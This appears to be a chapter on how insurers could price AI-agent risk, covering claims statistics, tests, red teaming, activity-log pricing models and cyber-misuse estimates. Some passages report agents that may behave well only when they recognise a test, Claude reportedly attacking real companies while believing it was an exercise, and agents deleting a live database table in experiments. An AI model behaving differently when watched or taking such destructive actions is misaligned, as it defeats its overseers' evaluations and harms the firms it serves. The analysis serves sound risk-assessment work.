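The example insurer can start with outside evidence, even though it is imperfect. Suppose it uses cyber and technology E&O claims at similar software firms to estimate a rate of 0.02 claims per firm-year. It then covers its first 300 customers for a year, and they make 3 claims, a rate of 0.01.

Neither number is fully reliable. The outside evidence comes mostly from losses that people and ordinary software caused. The insurer's own number is based on only three claims, which a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9% could plausibly have produced. Actuaries combine the two numbers through credibility weighting, which gives an insurer's own experience more weight as it accumulates.

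A common version assumes that claims arrive independently at an unknown rate λ per firm-year, so the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The insurer describes its initial beliefs about λ with a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b* and average *a*/*b*, where *b* is the weight of those beliefs in firm-years. For example, if outside evidence suggests 0.02 claims per firm-year and the insurer gives it the same weight as 100 firm-years of data, it sets *b* = 100 and *a* = 2, as if it had already seen 2 claims in 100 firm-years.

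After *x* claims in *n* firm-years, the updated belief is proportional to the initial belief times the probability of what the insurer saw:

$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}\times\lambda^{x}e^{-n\lambda}=\lambda^{a+x-1}e^{-(b+n)\lambda}$$

This is another gamma distribution, with the claims added to *a* and the firm-years added to *b*. The new estimate is its average:

$$\frac{a+x}{b+n}=\frac{2+3}{100+300}=0.0125$$

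The same answer comes from a weighted average. The insurer's own experience makes up 300 of the 400 firm-years and gets 75% of the weight, while the outside evidence gets 25%:

$$0.75\times0.01+0.25\times0.02=0.0125$$

With an average claim of $0.8 million, the expected annual loss falls from $16,000 to $10,000 per firm, or $10 million for all 1,000 firms. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true frequency lies between about 0.4% and 2.6%, so the original 2% could still be correct.

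The weight of 100 firm-years is a judgement. It means that, before any claims arrive, the insurer believes the true frequency is probably between 0.2% and 5.6%. Giving the outside evidence a weight of 1,000 firm-years would produce an estimate of about 1.8%, and a weight of 10 would produce about 1.0%. An insurer eager to sell could choose a weight that gives an attractive price, which is a good reason to fix the weight before looking at the claims.

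The formula also treats the 300 firms as independent trials. If all three claims came from one bad model update, the insurer has learned much less than the calculation implies.

### When nothing has happened yet

Now suppose that the example insurer covers all 1,000 firms for three years and has no catastrophes. If catastrophes occur independently at a rate λ per firm-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* firm-years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

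$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{3{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

If 3,000 firm-years pass without a catastrophe, the annual rate per firm is probably below about 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, the insurer would still expect one catastrophe a year among its customers. If each cost $50 million, catastrophes would add $50,000 a year to each firm's expected loss, five times the amount for ordinary claims. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 firm-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years at the insurer's current size.

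The record is even less informative about a fault that hits every customer at once, because 3,000 firm-years collected over three years then amount to only three independent observations. A fault with a 63% chance of striking each year would still have about a 5% chance of not striking in any of the three years. For losses this rare, an insurer needs other evidence, including expert judgement.

### How old data lose value

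Every calculation so far assumes that the frequency of losses stays constant while the insurer measures it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They work at METR, which tests AI models, and track the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model can complete half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months that Trout and colleagues cite. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

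Over a one-year policy, that means tenfold growth instead of eightfold. Losses won't necessarily grow as fast, because METR measures what models can do, not how often they cause damage. However, the insurer's past claims come from easier tasks.

Misuse can change even faster. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (roughly, "Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorized access") counts the breach reports that Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) received from companies each month. The last column is simple division.

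| 2026 | Breach reports | Reports per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

Japan had about two thirds as many reports of data breaches in the first 16 days of October as in the whole previous fiscal year, when the total was 1,256 according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the breaches to attackers' use of AI tools but gives no count.

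The number of separate attacks probably rose less than the number of reports. The figures are preliminary, a company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same breach, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many firms. An insurer could still face many claims from that one attack, because each firm may have its own policy.

Actuaries have two standard ways of dealing with a risk that changes over time. One is to give older data less weight. If the example insurer halves the weight of its data every six months, a firm-year from a year ago counts as a quarter of a firm-year, and a claim from then counts as a quarter of a claim. This limits how precise the estimate can become. However long the insurer collects data, its 1,000 customers never provide the equivalent of more than about 720 firm-years. At a frequency of 1.25%, that is about nine claims, which leaves the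 estimate uncertain by about a third in either direction.

The other is a trend factor, which adjusts past frequency for changes the insurer expects. If each customer runs 50% more tasks next year and claims per task fall by 20%, the trend factor is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which raises the estimate from 1.25% to 1.5%. But the example insurer has little solid evidence for either number, and the incident-to-usage ratio is too unreliable to estimate the change in claims per task. The insurer therefore assumes that the two changes cancel out and keeps the estimate at 1.25%.

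Trend factors work for gradual change but fail when change is sudden, as it was in the Japanese figures. Reports grew by about 13% a month from April to September. Extending that trend gives around 176 reports for the first 16 days of October, but the commission received nearly five times as many.

Late claims make frequency harder to estimate, because the newest data are the most relevant but the least complete. Anthropic took months to find some of its own test incidents. If the example insurer had received only 60% of its first year's claims when it did the calculation, the 3 claims would imply a total of 5, and the estimated frequency would rise from 1.25% to 1.75%.

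### What pooled data would add

If old data quickly lose relevance, an insurer with few customers can't collect enough data by waiting, but it can pool recent data with other insurers. Ten insurers like the example insurer, with the same six-month half-life, would together have an effective total of about 7,200 firm-years and 90 claims, which would cut the uncertainty from about a third to about a tenth. This works only if their customers are similar and their claims are mostly independent.

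Trout and colleagues favour the Closed Claims Project in anesthesiology as a precedent. Malpractice premiums for American anesthesiologists were rising in the 1970s, so insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to pool confidential claims files, study what had gone wrong and recommend safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

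Trout and colleagues report that the project is widely regarded as a major driver of the improvement. Medicine changed in other ways over those decades, so the before-and-after figures can't show how much of the improvement the project caused. The case is also better evidence that closed claims can help prevent losses than that they can help estimate how often losses occur. A closed-claim file can show how a patient was harmed, but it contains nothing about the operations that went well, so the death rates must have come from another source.

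Current proposals for AI have the same gap. CSIS wants the US government to build an incident database modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which aviation workers report problems voluntarily, and expects it to supply the missing data on how often losses occur. But Kumar and colleagues note NASA's own statement that the system's reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency. Trout and colleagues' preliminary list of what a shared AI database should record includes the type of system, the estimated loss and the root cause, but not the number of firms or tasks at risk. Insurers are well placed to add this, because they know how many customers they cover, including those that never make a claim.

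Trout and colleagues blame competition for insurers' reluctance to pool claims data, since an insurer with better data can pick better customers. Law is a smaller obstacle, at least in the United States, where an antitrust exemption lets insurers pool these data. Cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues hope that AI insurers will share sooner because their data become outdated within months, which leaves little reason to guard them. The opposite also seems possible, because when old data are nearly worthless, the insurer with this month's claims has an even bigger advantage over its rivals.

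Regulators won't close the gap soon. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the authorities that receive the reports have no duty to combine or publish them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. California's reporting law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and New York's will do the same from 2027. Neither law requires public disclosure. If a software firm's agent wiped a customer's database, the firm would usually have to report the loss to its insurer to get paid, but would not have to report it under either state's law.

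## Estimating losses from tests and activity logs

An insurer that lacks claims data can test its customers' agents instead of waiting for losses. Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re told a conference panel that insurers can estimate the frequency and severity of losses from lawsuits, or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them", The Royal Gazette reported. A few insurers already run such tests. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Armilla's underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks before insuring them. Most other insurers still price technology companies' AI cover from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as they would for any software firm.

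### Four kinds of test

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, contribute the least to a loss estimate. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Other leading models score close to that, so insurers can barely use the results to distinguish one customer from another. The 2% failure rate doesn't help them estimate losses either, because failing a short programming exercise causes no loss.

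A performance evaluation measures how often a particular agent, with its own tools and instructions, fails under the conditions expected in use. Suppose an agent that handles refunds pays the wrong amount in 4 of 2,000 realistic test cases. Its estimated failure rate is 0.2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.5%. This kind of test comes closest to estimating loss frequency, and Trout and colleagues recommend using its scores in pricing as "quasi-actuarial data". The insurer also needs to know the size of each error, since a refund that is $20 too high will never become a claim.

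Red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, mainly helps insurers estimate severity. If a red team persuades the refund agent to pay out $400,000 before a bank limit stops it, the insurer knows that a loss of that size is possible. The red team's success rate is not the frequency of losses, because its members choose the inputs most likely to work. For misuse, however, the insurer can estimate frequency by multiplying the success rate by the number of attacks. If 1 in 1,000 of the red team's malicious emails succeeds and criminals send the agent 500 such emails a year, the firm can expect 0.5 successful attacks a year. The insurer needs another source for the number of emails, such as the firm's mail filter, and criminals may become better at these attacks than the red team was.

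In fault injection, also known as chaos testing, engineers break something on purpose and watch how the agent reacts. For example, engineers could have tested the accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in charges by feeding it a corrupted entry and counting its retries. If a limit had stopped the agent after 100 of its roughly 15,000 requests, the same fault would have cost about $330. Insurers can use fault injection to estimate how large a loss would be after a fault, and the firm's own records to estimate how often faults occur.

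### What a clean test can rule out

Serious failures are hard to test for because they are much rarer than wrong refunds. Suppose the example insurer gives a customer's agent 10,000 test tasks and the agent takes no destructive action, such as deleting live data. As with a clean claims record, the insurer can divide 3 by the number of trials to get an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, here 3 in 10,000. But the customer runs a million tasks a year, so a failure rate at that limit would mean 300 destructive actions a year.

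The insurer's estimate from claims is 0.0125 claims per firm per year. To show by testing alone that destructive actions are no more frequent than that, the agent would have to complete this many tasks without a failure:

$$n=\frac{3}{0.0125/1{,}000{,}000}=240{,}000{,}000$$

That is as much work as 240 customers' agents do in a year. At 10 cents a task, the test would cost $24 million, more than twice the ordinary claims the insurer expects to pay for all 1,000 firms. A new version of the model could then make the result obsolete.

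Most destructive actions do not become claims, though, and the insurer can use this to lower the bound. The agent may lack permission to do what it tried to do, or someone may restore the data from a backup. Suppose that permissions fail to block 1% of attempted destructive actions, and that the firm can't recover from 1% of those that get through. The upper limit on unrecovered losses becomes

$$300\times0.01\times0.01=0.03\text{ a year}$$

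These two factors are much easier to test. To show that backups fail no more than 1% of the time, a firm needs about 300 successful restorations in a row, and a similar number of blocked attempts would show the same for permissions. With the original 10,000 tasks, the total is 10,600 tests, whereas reaching 0.03 with test tasks alone would take 100 million. The combined limit is less certain, because each of its three parts has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which leaves the insurer only 85% confident that all three hold.

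The bigger danger is that backups may be less reliable when permissions fail, but the multiplication assumes they are equally reliable. A firm that is careless about what its agents can do may also be careless about backups, and an agent with enough access to delete a database may have enough to delete its backups too. If backups fail in half of the cases where permissions have failed, the limit rises fiftyfold, from 0.03 to 1.5 losses a year. Testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal this. A better test would be to give the agent its real permissions in a replica of the firm's systems, have it delete the database, and then try to recover the data.

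### Whether test scores can support a price

In the June 2026 report *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, concludes that existing methods of evaluating models were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for it. Benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Pocock told Rosanes (2026) that insurers want to know how a model fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail together.

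Risk & Insurance lists five gaps that the report identifies. A model with a high score can still make things up or make inconsistent decisions. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Optimizing for the same narrow tests may make models more alike and give them shared weaknesses. Current methods don't measure whether failures would affect several policyholders at once. People can give a deployed system a practically infinite range of inputs, and no fixed set of tests or safeguards covers them all.

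Pocock also worries about models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, only to vetted partners. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said. This objection is weaker for the example insurer, because its customers can use the models their agents run on. With a customer's permission, the insurer can test the finished agent without special access from the model provider. Restricted models matter more for estimating what attackers might do, but the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on the same hacking tests.

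Most of the other criticism applies much more to benchmarks than to performance evaluations of a customer's own agent. Gallagher Re's recommendations support this. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the broker wants tests that use realistic and hostile inputs, are repeated as models change, and measure how stable a system's decisions are and how it fails. Those are better versions of the tests that Trout and colleagues recommend.

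Nobody has yet shown how to convert a score into dollars. Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers who wrote the commentary in Insurance Thought Leadership, wants evidence that a test result predicts the frequency of losses, corresponds to an expected severity, and works across a whole portfolio. Proeve has not seen this demonstrated publicly.

But an insurer can use tests without the full conversion if the tests rank customers correctly. Suppose performance evaluations divide the example insurer's customers into a better half and a worse half, and the worse half makes claims twice as often. The insurer keeps its overall claims-based frequency of 1.25%, but uses about 0.83% for the better half and 1.67% for the worse. Expected annual losses are about $6,700 and $13,300 per firm, instead of $10,000 for everyone. The tests supply only the ratio between the two groups, so it doesn't matter if they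 exaggerate everyone's failure rate by the same factor.

Confirming that ratio would take nearly three years. The 1,000 firms produce 12 or 13 claims a year, so the insurer would expect about eight from the worse half and four from the better half, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The insurer would need about 36 claims to clearly distinguish a two-to-one ratio from chance. By then most customers would be running different models. In the meantime, the insurer has to judge whether the tests resemble the customers' real work closely enough.

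Cost also limits testing. Running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance. If a tailored test cost the same, testing a customer once would cost about half of the $10,000 in claims that the example insurer expects to pay for that customer in a year. Testing after every major model update could cost more than the expected claims. Customers that use the same model and similar tools could share some of the expense.

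Proeve also raises two incentive problems. Customers fear that an insurer will use what it learns against them in a claim dispute. Insurers have a reason not to look too closely, because an insurer that finds a flaw and does nothing may face a claim for professional negligence. Questionnaires avoid both problems but are much less reliable. Cyber insurers spent years asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. According to Proeve, half of those who said yes had not set it up properly.

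### Agents that recognize a test

All of these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. This assumption is fairly safe for plain mistakes, since an agent that misreads dates will do so in both settings. It is less safe for misalignment, because a misaligned agent may have a reason to behave well until the test is over.

A test can also overstate the danger. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude seems to have been more willing to attack real companies because it believed it was in an exercise. The incidents involved only a handful of runs, and Anthropic had instructed the models to hack, so insurers can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary business agent would behave differently when it believes it is being tested.

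Even so, an insurer can calculate how much an agent's ability to recognize tests would affect the estimate. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of its 10,000 test tasks as tests and is always careful in those. Only the other 1,000 tasks are evidence of its normal behaviour, so the upper limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 destructive actions a year. If the agent recognizes every test, even 240 million clean test tasks would not lower the limit.

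Comparing tests with real work might solve this, but adding more tests of the same kind would not. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in 1 of every 10,000 test tasks and 5 of every 10,000 live tasks, the tests understate the live rate fivefold. The insurer needs the agent's activity logs to make this comparison.

### From an activity log to a claimable loss

Logs also contain far more data than claims do. If the example insurer's customers attempt one destructive action in every 100,000 tasks, their billion tasks a year will include 10,000 attempts, most of which permissions or backups make harmless. The insurer can use that many attempts to compare customers, but a year's dozen or so claims are too few. It still has to estimate how many attempts cause losses and how large those losses are.

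*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) offers the most complete method for estimating losses from tests and activity logs. It estimates a loss for each session, which is one piece of work that an agent does for a particular customer. In the paper's example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then runs a migration, which rewrites records in the customer's live database.

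First, fixed rules sort each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. The ten actions in the example are six reads, one edit to the program, one run of its tests, the migration, and a final check of the database.

Next, each action gets a score for irreversibility, α, between 0 and 1. Reading scores 0, editing a file whose earlier versions remain available scores 0.10, sending an email scores 0.80, and deleting something permanently scores 1. The action also gets scores for its reach (β), the agent's uncertainty (γ), its timing within the session (δ), and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss (ε). The action's risk is

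$$r=\alpha\left[w_\beta\,s(\beta)+w_\gamma\,\gamma+w_\delta\,\delta+w_\epsilon\,\epsilon\right],\qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function *s* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights *w* depend on the type of work. For the migration, with the weights for coding,

$$r=0.90\left[0.35\,s(0.85)+0.25(0.40)+0.15(0.80)+0.25(0.90)\right]=0.621$$

Because α multiplies everything else, an action that anyone can easily undo gets a low score even if it is uncertain or far-reaching. The edit to the program scores 0.081, and the other eight actions score 0.

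The third step combines the actions into one score for the session:

$$R=0.6\times\text{average risk}+0.4\times\text{tail average}$$

The tail average is the mean of the worst cases, here the riskiest fifth of the actions. It keeps a long series of harmless actions from hiding one dangerous one. Another formula converts the session's score, *R*, into a probability of failure, $p=s(6R-3)$. In the example, Xu and colleagues put the tail average at 0.621, which makes *R* 0.290 and *p* 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

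That calculation seems to contain a mistake. It uses 0.621, the score of the single riskiest action, as the average for the riskiest fifth of the ten actions. A fifth of ten is two, and the two riskiest actions average 0.351. With that average, the probability of failure falls to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The example includes a rule to intervene before an irreversible action if the probability of failure exceeds 15%, so with the corrected figure the migration would have gone ahead.

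Last, the method applies the customer's assets and the terms of the contract. The expected claimable loss is

$$L=p\,v\,(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min(\max(S-D,0),\,C)\right]$$

where *S* is the size of the loss, which depends on the customer's assets, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the limit, and ρ is the share of the insured loss that the customer bears. The factor *v* reduces the amount when the log leaves doubt about whether the agent was responsible. Suppose a failure costs $29,200, the deductible is $2,000, the limit is $25,000, *v* is 0.9, and ρ is zero. The limit caps the payment at $25,000, and with the original 22.1% the expected claim is about $5,000. With the $100,000 deductible from the earlier example policy, the same session could never produce a claim.

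An insurer should not use these probabilities without adjusting them. The default formula gives a 4.7% chance of failure even for a session in which the agent only reads files, which has an *R* of 0. At a firm that runs a million tasks a year, that would mean 47,000 failures a year, while the example insurer expects 0.0125 claims. Xu and colleagues also calculate a premium of $12,324 for the migration session, which is more than the example insurer expects to pay out for a firm's whole year of work. They do say that insurers must recalibrate the formula for each type of work and that their figures are not final rates.

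### How well the method performs

Xu and colleagues used a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 sessions to compare log-based prices with a single price for everyone. Log-based pricing reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per session. However, their simulator first drew each session's true chance of failure and then generated the scores for its actions from that number, with a little noise added. The improvement is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because the scores were bound to be informative.

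The single price is also a weak baseline. In Xu and colleagues' scenario, the average expected claim per session is about $75,200 for financial work, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for document work. If the four kinds of work are equally common, a single price has to be about $19,900 to cover expected claims. Document customers then overpay by almost $20,000 a session, while financial customers underpay by about $55,000. When Xu and colleagues simulated this market, the low-risk customers left, financial customers made up more of the remaining pool, and the price rose towards the cost of covering financial work. This clearly illustrates adverse selection, but an insurer could remove most of the subsidy from low-risk to high-risk customers by charging a different price for each kind of work, without reading any logs.

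Xu and colleagues tested the method on SWE-smith, a collection of logs from coding agents. The agents' actions are real, but the researchers supplied the customers, the value of their assets and the cost of failures themselves. An expert reviewed the suggested labels for 300 sessions and accepted 295 without changes.

That result supports the sorting rules much more than the dollar amounts. A reviewer can look at a log and agree that an action was irreversible, affected live data and deserved a high-risk label, but the log doesn't show whether the loss would have been $3,000 or $300,000. The reviewer could accept the same labels even if every assumed loss were ten times too large. The reviewer also worked from suggested answers, which tends to encourage agreement, and found the rationale for a loss fully convincing in only 53.7% of sessions and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues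 acknowledge that the audit does not validate the size of losses. To check the sizes, they compared their assumptions with 31 public cases, but these range from the Air Canada chatbot to the estimated $2.3 billion cost of a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a payment processor, so almost any assumption could fit within them.

The best evidence on how well the risk score ranks sessions comes from 5,000 SWE-smith sessions, where its AUC was 0.637. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failed session above a randomly chosen successful one, so the risk score misorders about 36 of every 100 such pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls did only slightly better, at 0.676, and is much harder to explain to a customer.

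Even 0.637 may overstate how well the method works. The session score *R* alone reached only 0.548, and Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to fitting two numbers in the formula that turns *R* into a probability. But AUC depends only on the order of the sessions, and a formula that always gives a riskier session a higher probability doesn't change that order, so the improvement must come from something else. In addition, "failure" here means that the agent did not complete its coding task, which usually harms nobody. An agent can also complete its task and still leak a customer's data.

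Logs may be more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that calls for a review before an irreversible action when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. For example, it would call for an $80 review that would prevent half of a $400 expected claim. On 1,000 SWE-smith sessions, this rule cut the mean loss in the worst 5% of sessions by 72%, to $3,069, while interrupting 18.8% of sessions. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change or payment interrupted 25.7% of sessions and left that mean at $5,018. More accurate premiums alone did not reduce it, because they change only who pays for a loss.

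The comparison between the two rules is probably more reliable than the 72% figure. Nobody reviewed these sessions while they were running, so the size of the reduction depends on assumptions about what each failure would have cost and how much of that cost a review would have prevented.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of similar sessions. Their reason is mathematical: the number of sessions an insurer needs before log-based prices reliably beat a single price grows in proportion to the number of features it uses to describe a session. A defined role keeps the number of features down by limiting what the agent can do and how long a session can last. For an agent that may use any tool for any purpose, that number has no natural limit, and last month's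 sessions may be of little use in predicting next month's.

Their proof also assumes that sessions are independent and all come from the same distribution. Changing the model can break both assumptions even when the role stays the same, so they suggest reassessing the risk after major upgrades.

This restriction leaves out many of the losses that most concern insurers. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that set themselves new goals, so their method doesn't cover some of the more serious forms of misalignment. They also recommend refusing claims for losses caused by prompt injection unless the customer followed agreed security measures, whereas the example insurer's policy covers agents that outsiders have manipulated. The method works best for a well-behaved agent that does a narrow job and occasionally makes an expensive mistake.

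### Pricing single jobs and single actions

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose insuring one job at a time. They use the example of an agent that exchanges currency, which must receive the customer's money before anyone can check the result. The agent's provider may have to post collateral, which it forfeits if the job fails, and an underwriter insures the rest. If *M* is the money at risk, *c* the share that the collateral covers, and λ an allowance for capital, costs and profit, then

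$$\text{premium}=\hat p\,(1-c)\,M\,(1+\lambda)$$

For a $10,000 job with an estimated failure probability $\hat p$ of 2%, 40% collateral and a 25% allowance, the premium is $150.

The difficult part is estimating the probability of failure. Hua and colleagues model an underwriter that sometimes flags safe jobs as dangerous and sometimes misses dangerous ones. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, and the underwriter flags 1% of safe jobs and misses 10% of dangerous ones, it will estimate the chance at about 1.1%, eleven times too high. When failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can account for most of the price. Their simulation tests how the payment scheme works and is not meant to match real failure rates.

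Xu and colleagues tested a premium of this type in a simulated portfolio and found it far too low. At one setting, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 1.7% of simulations. Adding a charge based on the tail average raised that share to 23.8%, and a larger charge raised it to 79.8%, but higher prices also drove buyers away. The larger charge still left a shortfall in one simulation out of five, although a real insurer would also have capital and reinsurance. Xu and colleagues also object that Hua and colleagues' premium for the database migration, $3,732, is less than the expected loss of $6,453. This criticism may be too harsh, because the provider's forfeited collateral is supposed to pay part of that loss.

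*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) goes further and prices each action before the agent takes it. Every agent has a risk budget, and each risky action uses up some of it. If the agent tries to delete a database table and the budget is too small, the system records the request instead of carrying it out. The budget needed to release half of an agent's authority varied 22-fold, from 289 units for a simulated refund service to 6,457 for database work. These units reflect the losses Chen assigned to each action, so they do not show that database work is 22 times as risky.

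A small live experiment reveals more about how models differ. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented every loss in 30 runs, but this was guaranteed because the harmful actions required far more than 500 units. With 6,500 units, enough to delete a table that was still in use, two OpenAI models each deleted it in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Five runs per model are too few to set a price, but they suggest that an insurer should record which model an agent uses as well as its permissions.

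Chen's stress tests also found a loophole that would worry any insurer whose policies have a deductible or limit for each event. In an early version, a $500 refund required 675 units, while ten $50 coupons required none. Chen closed the loophole by adding up related payments before deciding whether to allow any of them.

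## Estimating the probability of catastrophic misuse and misalignment

Claims, tests and activity logs record events that have already happened, either in real use or in testing. The example insurer also needs to estimate the probability that a failure in one provider's model will cause losses at many of the firms using it, an event its customers have never experienced. A few years without such an event would rule out only very high rates, so the insurer has to build its estimate from smaller pieces.

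Splitting a catastrophic event into steps makes its probability easier to estimate, because the steps are more familiar than the whole. Few people can say how likely criminals are to exploit one flaw in an AI model to rob hundreds of firms in a week, but security staff know something about how many gangs are active, how often they attempt attacks and how often somebody stops them.

### Four terms for misuse

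For misuse, the chain usually has four terms:

$$\text{expected annual loss}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}$$

Suppose 50 criminal groups target one industry, each makes 4 serious attempts a year, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs $20 million. The expected loss is then $4 million a year.

AI can change every term. Weil and colleagues expect it to make attacks more sophisticated, cheaper and faster to run, and available to more people. Wider access raises the number of attackers, lower cost raises the number of attempts, and better techniques raise the chance of success. Damage rises if attackers can attack larger firms. If AI doubled the first three terms and raised the damage by half, the expected loss would rise twelvefold, to $48 million.

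All four numbers are guesses, and a simulation shows how their uncertainties combine. The insurer gives each number a range, draws a random value from each range, multiplies the four values, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The average of the results is the expected loss, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that each best guess is within a factor of 3 of the truth, and thinks it equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is probably within a factor of 9 of $4 million, or between about $440,000 and $36 million. With a lognormal distribution, the standard choice for errors of this kind, each term has a spread σ of 0.668 on a logarithmic scale, and the expected loss is

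$$\$4\text{ million}\times e^{4\sigma^2/2}=\$9.8\text{ million}$$

This is more than double the figure from the best guesses, because an estimate that is nine times too low understates the loss by far more dollars than one that is nine times too high overstates it. If the errors are correlated, as they would be if one expert overrated criminals on every term, the product could be off by a factor of 81 and the expected loss would be $142 million. Most of that would come from a few extreme draws.

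### SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has applied this chain to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models, built with a method that a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes in full. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state's top-priority espionage operation, and include data theft, the sale of stolen access, flooding a service with traffic, ransomware, and sabotage of infrastructure. Ransomware and sabotage each have two models, one for a small target and one for a large target.

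Murray and colleagues first estimated each term for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They used police and government data, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from the previous two or three years. An expert reviewed each model. To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divided it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that every step must succeed for the attack to succeed.

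Multiplying the average success rates of the steps in an attack would understate the risk. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass any step 90% of the time, while the other half pass 10% of the time. The average is 50%, and multiplying it across three steps gives a 12.5% chance of success. The true chance is 36.5%, because the attackers who pass one step are mostly the skilled ones, who are likely to pass the next.

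Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. This shortcut is exact for an attack that always runs in order, because completing one step then means that all the earlier ones were completed. They note that real attacks do not always run in order. When an attack does not, the shortcut misses a little of the effect. In the example, it would give 33.6%.

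To estimate what AI adds, they tied the terms to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The experts estimated, for instance, how likely a step would be to succeed if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task. Anyone can then use a new model's benchmark scores to update the estimate without asking the experts again.

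Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited did this for ransomware attacks on small firms. For each of ten terms and steps, and each of five benchmark tasks, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from one another without having to agree.

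An expert needs weeks to make fifty such estimates, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score also represented the state of the art, so the model was in effect estimating how much systems like itself would help criminals.

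### What the models found

The simulations compared expected losses without AI to expected losses in two cases where attackers had AI. In the first, they had the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In the second, they had an AI that could solve every task. Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the 2025 AI, most of all for amateur phishing, and were significantly higher still with the AI that could solve every task.

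None of the four terms explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause. Claude said this was because more attempts raise the risk of arrest and need infrastructure that criminals lack. The jump in Japanese breach reports in October 2026 suggests that this reasoning may be too cautious, although an increase in the number of attackers could also explain the jump.

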